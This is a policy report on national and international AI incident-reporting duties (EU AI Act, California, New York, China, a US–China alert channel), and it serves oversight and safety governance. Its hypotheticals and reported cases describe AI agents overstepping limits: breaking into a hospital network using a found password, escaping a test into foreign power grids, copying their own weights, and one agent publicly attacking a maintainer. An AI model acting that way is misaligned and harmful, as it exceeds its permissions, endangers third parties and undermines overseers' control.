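The system focuses on near misses because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio for AI may be different, but an industry will have few cases to learn from if it studies only its disasters.

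The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information that no other source provided. Separately, airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power, investigates incidents.

The same design worked much less well on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration also asked NASA to run a confidential system for near misses, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, and some of its other voluntary programmes depend on partnerships with unions. AI companies have almost no unions, compete fiercely and sell to many different industries. Wei and Heim are therefore unsure whether the aviation model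 would suit AI.

### Voluntary or mandatory, confidential or public

Few reporting systems both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, because people are less candid with an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

Mandatory reporting is most useful for severe harm that a company would prefer to hide. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply 90% of the reports in the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices. A study of American data breaches found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies improved their security.

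Companies also exploit unclear rules. Some states did not require companies to disclose breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A duty to report "serious" AI incidents could have similar gaps unless lawmakers define the term carefully.

A country can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase recommend mandatory reports of certain incidents, voluntary reports of others, and a simple way for the public to report incidents. They found that American healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had left incidents unrecorded and produced data that researchers could not compare. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the EU's aviation rules, which include both kinds of reporting, require the removal of identifying details, and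 protect people from punishment for honest mistakes.

Confidentiality encourages candour, while publication lets outsiders learn from a failure and judge the company's response. Aviation gets some of both benefits by collecting reports in confidence and sharing them without names. This would be harder for the most advanced AI because only a few companies develop it, so a description of an unusual agent might identify its developer even without a name. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a related trade-off in which detailed categories are more informative, but a rare combination of them can identify the reporter.

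### Why companies hold back

McGregor attributes companies' silence to legal liability. A frank account of what went wrong can help engineers, but it can also help anyone suing the company, and an American court can order the company to hand it over. This legal risk has become more obvious since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome.

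He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but its competitors, including those abroad, would learn nothing from its failures. Legal protection for shared reports might persuade companies to share what they collect. To be fair to victims, such a law could keep the report out of court but let them prove the same facts with other evidence.

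McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents. Officials already have experience with software vulnerabilities, and sharing information about them causes less political conflict than recording harms for which someone could sue. But many accidents involve no attacker, so a scheme limited to security could miss many of those that most need explaining. In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, which is not a representative sample, 87 of the 184 records involving real harm were safety failures that no adversary had triggered.

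Even in aviation, fear for their reputation or career can also keep people from reporting incidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame and stigma discourages reports. It also cites evidence that voluntary reporting in the US tends to rise after accidents. Reports may therefore increase suddenly because people are more alert, not because flying has become more dangerous.

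### Estimating what the records miss

Investigators can sometimes estimate the number of unreported accidents by comparing independent records. Suppose one database lists 100 accidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The second database contains 40% of the accidents in the first. If it also contains 40% of all accidents, the total is about 200. The two databases together list 140 different accidents, so about 60 are in neither.

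Estimating the total number of accidents from the overlap between two databases works only if an accident in one is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. AI databases don't meet this condition because they use many of the same news sources. They record the same famous accidents and miss the same obscure ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate undisclosed events from duplicate reports. Confidential reports from companies would provide a more independent source to compare with the press.

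Collecting reports from more sources can also help. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute, and air traffic staff often add details to reports that others have filed.

Better reports would still not fully explain why an AI system failed. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) notes that failures depend on where and how people use a system, that later changes to its data or model can introduce faults, and that its internal workings are hard to interpret. Dixon and Frase therefore propose an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents, much as the transport board does for aviation. The company could alert the board with a short first report and add logs and findings later.

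### Counts and rates

Even a complete list of accidents would not reveal whether AI was becoming safer. According to Booth (2026), reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Use of AI was growing too, and so was press interest in it. Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that a count mixes together:

reported harms = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

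Suppose people give AI agents 100 million tasks in one year, one task in a million causes harm, and the press reports 10% of the cases. There are 100 harms and 10 reports. The next year, people give agents 300 million tasks, the risk per task halves, and the press reports 20% of the cases. There are now 150 harms and 30 reports, so the number of reports has tripled even though the risk per task has halved.

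Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the trends in use and harm separately. They would call this example "mitigating" because harm per use has fallen as use has grown, even though total harm has increased by half. Analysts can still estimate a trend from a biased record if the share of harms reported stays constant, because that share cancels out when they compare one year with another. If the share changes, the estimated trend will be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the evidence is too weak for even a rough one.

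Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows that the number of entries in a database can be a poor measure of harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of harms behind those entries rose far more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries each described many cases. One of these entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

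A similar mistake can make one kind of system look more dangerous than another. In Kumar and colleagues' main sample, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for AI assistants. But many of the records about assistants came from researchers who had found a weakness before it hurt anyone. Comparing the actual risks requires knowing how many systems of each type were in use and how much work they did. These figures are not public for most AI harms, so a shared record would be far more useful if companies also reported how much people used their systems.

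## National reporting duties and the gaps between them

Some governments now require AI companies to report accidents. In July 2025 Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow a year later. Because the laws differ, a company may have to report one accident to several offices on different deadlines but have no duty to report another.

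### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both rely on the same definition of a serious incident, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

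- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. *Article 73*, as published online by the European Commission, requires the company that provides such a system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where it happened. The company has 15 days to report, or ten if someone died, or two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the inquiry without first telling the authorities. The national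 authority must notify the Commission immediately.

The second duty, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the EU market. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports and lists what they should include. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in other ways.

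The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. A company's first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. These details make up much of what the OECD's common form leaves out. A company doesn't have to report a near miss alone, but when it reports a serious incident, it must include any related pattern of near misses it has detected.

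The reporting period under the Code starts when the company learns that its model was involved, while under Article 73 it can start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer waits 12 days before telling the provider, the provider may have only three of its 15 days left.

### What the EU has postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation delays the main rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It does not delay the incident-reporting duty in Article 73, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But the delayed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty has little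 or nothing to apply to yet. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the postponed requirements.

Even after those dates, the Act will generally not cover high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The EU did not postpone the reporting duty for general-purpose models. It took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

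The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and receives serious incident reports about them. The Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Dublin caused harm in Portugal, this provision would require the Office to inform the Irish authority, but not the Portuguese one. Some countries may have no authority ready to receive a report. Forkast, a news site, reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026.

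### California, New York and China

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a similar duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law. An encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

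- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk that becomes reality
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the term means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

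American and European duties therefore cover different events. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the Code requires a report within five days, but the American provisions on access to weights do not apply. If a model deceives its developer but does no harm, the American laws may require a report, although this is not a serious incident under the EU definition. A system that discriminates against loan applicants could cause a serious incident under EU law by violating their rights, but not a critical safety incident under either state's law.

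California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). New York will give them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or have good reason to believe so (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). A week before the governor signed it, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

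China's AI rules mainly concern content. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes rules from 2023 that require providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report to the authorities. Similar rules cover deepfakes. China's general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. These rules could apply to an AI accident that disrupted a network in China.

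The table compares the AI-specific duties as they stood in December 2026.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models, under the Code | California | New York | China: generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Formally, but the rules defining "high-risk" are delayed | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider of a public service |
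| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Unlawful content or misuse |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Promptly |
| Recipient | National authority or AI Office | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
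| Near misses | No | Only as part of a report on a serious incident | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | No |
| Internal use | No | Yes, but unclear for unreleased models | Yes | Yes | No |
| May the report go abroad? | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement | The law names only state and federal recipients | Access restricted to authorised staff | No express provision |

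### An accident in a hospital

Suppose in December 2026 an American company is using an AI agent internally to maintain its software. Looking for more computing power, the agent finds a password online and enters the network of a hospital group in Portugal. It shuts down the patient records system, and surgeons postpone operations for three days, but nobody is injured. The hospital reports a cyberattack by unknown criminals to the national authorities. Nine days after the break-in, an engineer at the AI company reads the agent's logs and realises what happened.

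Article 73 does not apply, because the company never put the agent on the European market as a high-risk system. If the underlying model is on sale in Europe and the company has signed the Code, the AI Office should receive a report. If the company classifies the accident as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the report is due on day 11, two days after the engineer's discovery. Because the hospital recovered, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible and classify the accident as a cybersecurity breach, which would make the report due on day 14. The Portuguese authorities receive the report only "as applicable", so they may still be investigating the accident as a crime.

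If the company has not released the model, the AI Office may not be told about the incident. The Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The company could argue that its agent was part of that work. The AI Office could reply that routine software maintenance is not development of the model, or that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The outcome would affect whether companies must report accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an internal test.

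California would probably receive no report, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer. New York's law would give the same result once in force. The 24-hour rules apply only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a danger to patients in Portugal would not trigger them.

If a patient died because of a postponed operation, the company would have to report the death to the AI Office by day 19, although it should already have reported the breach. If the accident counted as a loss of control that caused the death, the company would have to notify California by day 24. New York's deadline would be day 12.

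These laws do not require the company to tell the hospital in either version. The hospital would depend on the authorities to pass on the news or on the company to come forward, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Chinese authorities would receive no report, nor would governments elsewhere whose hospitals might be exposed to similar agents. Other AI developers would learn of the accident only if the company or a regulator told them.

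### Legal barriers to passing reports abroad

EU law requires national authorities to tell the Commission about serious incidents. If they find that an AI system breaks the rules in more than one country, they must also inform the other member states.

The Act sets stricter conditions for sharing confidential information outside the EU. The Commission and member states may share it with regulators in other countries only when this is necessary and they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. In California, reports go to an emergency management office, which may not count as a regulatory authority and so may not qualify for such an agreement. The Act still lets officials issue warnings across borders, so they could probably describe a failure in general terms without revealing trade secrets.

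California law allows officials to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list includes no foreign regulator, so officials have no clear permission to send one a report, though the law may not forbid it. The federal government could pass reports on to foreign regulators if its own rules allowed that.

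A foreign government also cannot request the documents as a member of the public, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions sent to legislators may omit material that companies call trade secrets. If the Portuguese patient died, the AI Office and California could each hold a report on the same accident without knowing about the other's.

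### Arguments for and against compulsory reporting

The main argument for requiring companies to report accidents is that the company bears the cost of disclosure, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose disclosing an accident would cost a company $3 million in lawsuits and lost sales, but would help ten other developers avoid losses of $1 million each. Disclosure would produce a net gain of $7 million, yet the company would be better off staying silent. A legal duty changes this only if the expected penalty is large enough. In this example, New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be too small, even if the company were certain to be caught. The reputational damage from a discovered cover-up might be a stronger deterrent.

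Voluntary commitments had left a large gap. The Future of Life Institute reviewed material from as late as October 2025 and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Compulsory reports can also help a regulator connect events that look isolated to each company. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early-warning system for harmful patterns and a way to hold providers accountable.

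Fear of punishment can make companies less candid, as it does in other industries. It can also lead them to protect themselves by reporting many trivial events, which would make the important ones harder to find. Vague definitions make both problems worse. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for leaving it unclear when an incident counts as serious, so authorities in different countries may apply different thresholds.

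Developers have raised practical objections too. At a workshop held by the US standards agency in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, presented *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026). It urged governments to define incidents precisely and to avoid deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It also warned that companies might share less with one another if information-sharing schemes accidentally triggered reporting duties.

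The objection to short deadlines is weaker when a company can report in stages. The Code lets companies say that some information is still missing and submit the root cause analysis later. New York requires little at first. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a report must contain the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could write that within 72 hours without knowing why the model failed.

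The Forum's other warning, that reporting rules do not replace the ability to respond, is harder to answer. An office that receives a report about a dangerous agent needs the authority to act and staff who can understand the report. California's first annual report on the incidents its office has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports begin in 2028. These reports should give the first public indication of how often companies report through the American channels, though a low number could mean few accidents, a high reporting threshold or poor compliance.

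### Proposed remedies

A single form would save companies work when they report to several governments. Much of the required content already overlaps. The Code's list of nine items covers the date and description that New York requires. A joint form would mainly have to add why the event qualifies under each law and whether it involved internal use. It would not change which accidents companies must report or when.

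Mutual recognition goes further by letting one report satisfy several laws. The EU already does something similar between its own laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that banks and other financial companies must report major computer failures under a separate law, so they also report an incident under the AI Act only when it affects fundamental rights.

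Recognition between countries would be riskier because their thresholds differ so much. If the EU accepted Californian reports in place of its own, it could wait 15 days to learn of a disruption to critical infrastructure that companies must now report within two days. It would not learn of the first version of the hospital accident at all. Governments could avoid this by recognising only reports that meet the strictest deadline and the broadest definition, though companies might then face the heaviest requirements everywhere. Recognition would make little sense between California's rules and China's rules on unlawful content, because they deal with different problems.

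Legal gateways would instead leave each country's reporting duties unchanged and let regulators exchange the reports they receive. The EU already has such a provision but needs confidentiality agreements to use it. California could add foreign regulators to its list of recipients, perhaps with limits on how they may use the information. Companies could also use the reporting form to consent to sharing a copy with named foreign regulators. American pesticide reporting shows that many organisations can share information about the same products, through a network that Wei and Heim describe as including doctors, poison control centres, state governments, the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

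Sharing reports more widely increases the chance of a leak, and a detailed account of how an agent entered a hospital could help someone attack another one. Regulators could reduce that danger by sharing a short description first and releasing technical details only to an authority that needs them. But they can share only what companies have sent them. If nobody were hurt in the hospital accident, California would have no report to share unless it also widened its definition of a critical safety incident.

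## Warning other governments about a serious accident

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Reports required by California and EU law go to authorities there, so Australia would not be guaranteed to hear about such an accident. An alert channel could close that gap by letting one government warn another quickly, often before anyone knows the cause.

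### How an alert channel works

Suppose an engineer at an American company discovers at 3 a.m. that an AI agent has escaped from a test and is entering the networks of Chinese power companies. Her company calls a government office in Washington, where an official decides whether the accident is serious enough to report to Beijing. If it is, the official contacts a duty officer there, who has to be at work at that hour and know which Chinese agency can protect the power companies.

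The message should state what happened and when, which networks the agent has entered, how to block it, and which of these facts are still uncertain. The duty officer then has to check that the message really came from Washington. AI can imitate a voice or an official letter, so the two governments would need to exchange codes beforehand. Beijing replies to confirm receipt and to ask questions, such as whether copies of the agent might still be running. Washington sends updates until the danger has passed, and later explains the cause.

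A failure at any of these steps can make the warning useless. In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached Russian radar operators, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear command briefcase was already active when the rocket fell into the sea.

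### Deciding what deserves an alert

Governments also need to agree beforehand on which accidents are serious enough to warn each other about. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates after comparing AI laws with emergency rules in health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields. An official works through the criteria in order, then either escalates the incident for an international response, sends an alert that gives other countries information or offers help, or discards the incident as needing no international action.

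| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or is the developer unsure that it can control its system? | Escalate | Continue |
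| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Has any type of harm reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Do other countries need to help contain the harm or respond to its spread? | Escalate, or in milder cases alert | Continue |
| 7 | Does permanent damage have consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
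| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

Step 3 leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has copied its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. By the time there is proof of harm, it may be too late to prevent more.

Step 4 is for problems that look small one at a time. Incidents count as a cluster if they share a cause and happen within a set period. That period is about 30 days for incidents involving the same model or component, 60 days for those involving similar uses or users, and 90 days when different companies' models independently behave in the same way, because patterns across companies take longer to notice.

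At step 6, the official escalates the incident if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. Otherwise, the official considers whether harm is still spreading across borders. If it is, the official escalates the incident when stopping the harm requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible. If neither is true, the incident leads to an alert.

Step 7 covers accidents that are over but have left permanent damage. For example, a company might block a source of corrupted training data within hours but still have to retrain every model that used it. Officials rarely know at first how much of the damage is permanent, so Gomez and colleagues advise them to assume the worst case consistent with the first report and revise their estimate later.

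Gomez and colleagues considered including a question about intent in the flowchart but left it out, because officials can rarely establish intent at the start and do not need to know it to decide whether to involve other countries. Officials can therefore still give a timely warning about an accident that looks like an attack.

In the earlier example, an American company's agent shuts down a Portuguese hospital group's patient records for three days without injuring anyone. If the company is not sure it can stop the agent, step 3 requires escalation. If it has already stopped the agent, the result depends on whether three days of postponed operations count as "substantial" harm, which is Level 3, or "severe" harm, which is Level 4. At Level 3, with no permanent damage, the accident would probably reach step 8 and produce an alert, because patients could easily have died and other companies'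 agents could fail in the same way.

Oddly, if an American system causes harm only in Portugal and the danger is over, step 6 does not require the US to warn anyone, because the harm is confined to one country.

### How the criteria performed on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their flowchart on ten incidents. Five led to escalation: a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, sexualised images that Grok users made of people without their consent, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two linked cases of Russian disinformation.

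Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent looked into the background of a software maintainer who had rejected its code, then attacked him publicly.

The flowchart excluded the other three: an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, and an allegation that OpenAI had failed to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

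Most of the ten incidents involved misuse, so they provide little evidence of how the criteria would handle a fast-moving accident. Gomez and colleagues propose to exclude no field, but in their test they discarded one case because it was military, though it would have been the most severe of the ten. They suggest that a civilian system may need a way to refer such cases elsewhere.

The severity scale also worked poorly for psychological harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors such as mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts, but the case did not reach Level 4 in any category of the scale, which mainly measures tangible damage. It escalated only because the harm was spreading across borders. The paper is inconsistent about why the Grok images case escalated, citing the severity test in one passage and cross-border spread in another.

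This kind of harm has no clear beginning or end, so a rule that required an alert whenever it was present would trigger alerts constantly. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on a baseline rate and sending an alert only when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses.

Missing information caused many of the remaining difficulties. A developer can see what its model did but often doesn't know what happened to the people affected, and a hospital treating them can't see what caused the harm. Some patterns could be visible only to an organisation with reports from several companies. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaign, which no developer's systems had detected. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend working through past incidents step by step to find out who could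 have seen what, and when.

### Earlier warning systems

Governments have set up similar systems for nuclear weapons, nuclear power and disease.

On 30 September 1971 the US and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of a nuclear war that neither intended. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. They also had to do so if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The two governments would send urgent messages mainly over the text-only hotline they had set up in 1963.

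Because the agreement covered unexplained events, a government could send a warning before it knew what had happened. The agreement had no inspectors or penalties, and relied on both sides' fear of the same disaster and on each government's direct control of its own weapons. Governments have less control over AI, and a private company will often be the first to know about an accident.

The second system is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries about the explosion. It acknowledged the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination that day.

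The Convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government must notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then send further details as they become available, such as the suspected cause and weather conditions. Each country names a contact point.

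The Convention sets no deadline in hours and does not specify how large a release must be before a government has to report it, so a reluctant government can delay. But other countries can measure radiation, which makes a large accident hard to hide. AI accidents are often harder to trace, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

The International Health Regulations have the clearest threshold of the three. Governments revised them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. When health officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they answer four questions:

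- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. The WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak it has heard about from other sources, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

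A similar test could work for AI. An agent that unexpectedly copied itself onto servers abroad would be both unusual and likely to spread, so it would qualify even if it had not yet done any damage. The officials would not need to know why it had happened. Gomez and colleagues point out that governments can report an outbreak to the WHO without confirming its cause.

### When governments are punished for speaking up

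South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days the UK, the EU, the US and others restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for detecting the variant quickly. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions, but the WHO cannot force governments to lift them.

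A government that expects other countries to respond to a warning with costly restrictions has a reason to stay silent. Suppose reporting a disease outbreak would lead to restrictions costing the government $1 billion. If it says nothing, there is a 60% chance that others will find out anyway and impose restrictions costing $1.2 billion. Silence then has an expected cost of $720 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, though neighbouring countries may suffer serious harm as a result. Reporting becomes the cheaper choice if other countries agree to sufficiently mild restrictions on governments that report, or if better monitoring raises the chance of discovery above 83%.

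South Africa kept reporting, and its scientists announced two more lineages of Omicron in April 2022. A less open government might stop reporting after the same treatment.

Other countries might respond to a warning about an AI accident by banning the developer's products or refusing to sell advanced chips to its home country. They could encourage early warnings by promising not to use them as grounds for sanctions, but they would still need to be free to block a faulty model until its developer had fixed it.

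### The channel between the US and China

President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formally establish one. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials there discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he did not explain how it would work.

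During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel. The White House published its account on 25 September and China its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the wording is almost identical. In both accounts, the governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

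The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese text uses AI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the White House now uses it for all AI because Trump dislikes the term "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither China's statement nor *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, used it. The channel therefore appears to cover incidents involving today's AI systems, though an agreed definition would remove any doubt.

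The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. China mentioned a planned memorandum of understanding on the subject in its statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear from the published wording whether the governments would use the AI channel, the military one or both if a military AI system malfunctioned.

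In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes, he described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. A channel defined that way might not cover a warning about a dangerous model from a third country.

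Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was friendly but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The US was also rejecting global rules on AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The main AI result Bessent announced afterwards concerned military decisions, not the alert channel.

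It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. The official texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the governments count the New York talks as the first. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described those talks as AI dialogues. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Press accounts of the summit describe talks between the leaders but no separate session on AI. The exchange may have taken place as part of the summit or in private, or it may not have happened.

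The governments also have not published an alert threshold, a response time or the names of the offices that will staff the channel. The table compares what they have announced with the older systems.

| | 1971 agreement | 1986 Convention | Health Regulations | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear incident or warning signal that could lead to war | Radioactive release that may affect another country | Two "yes" answers or a listed disease | "Serious incidents", with no public definition |
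| Deadline | Immediately | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Not published |
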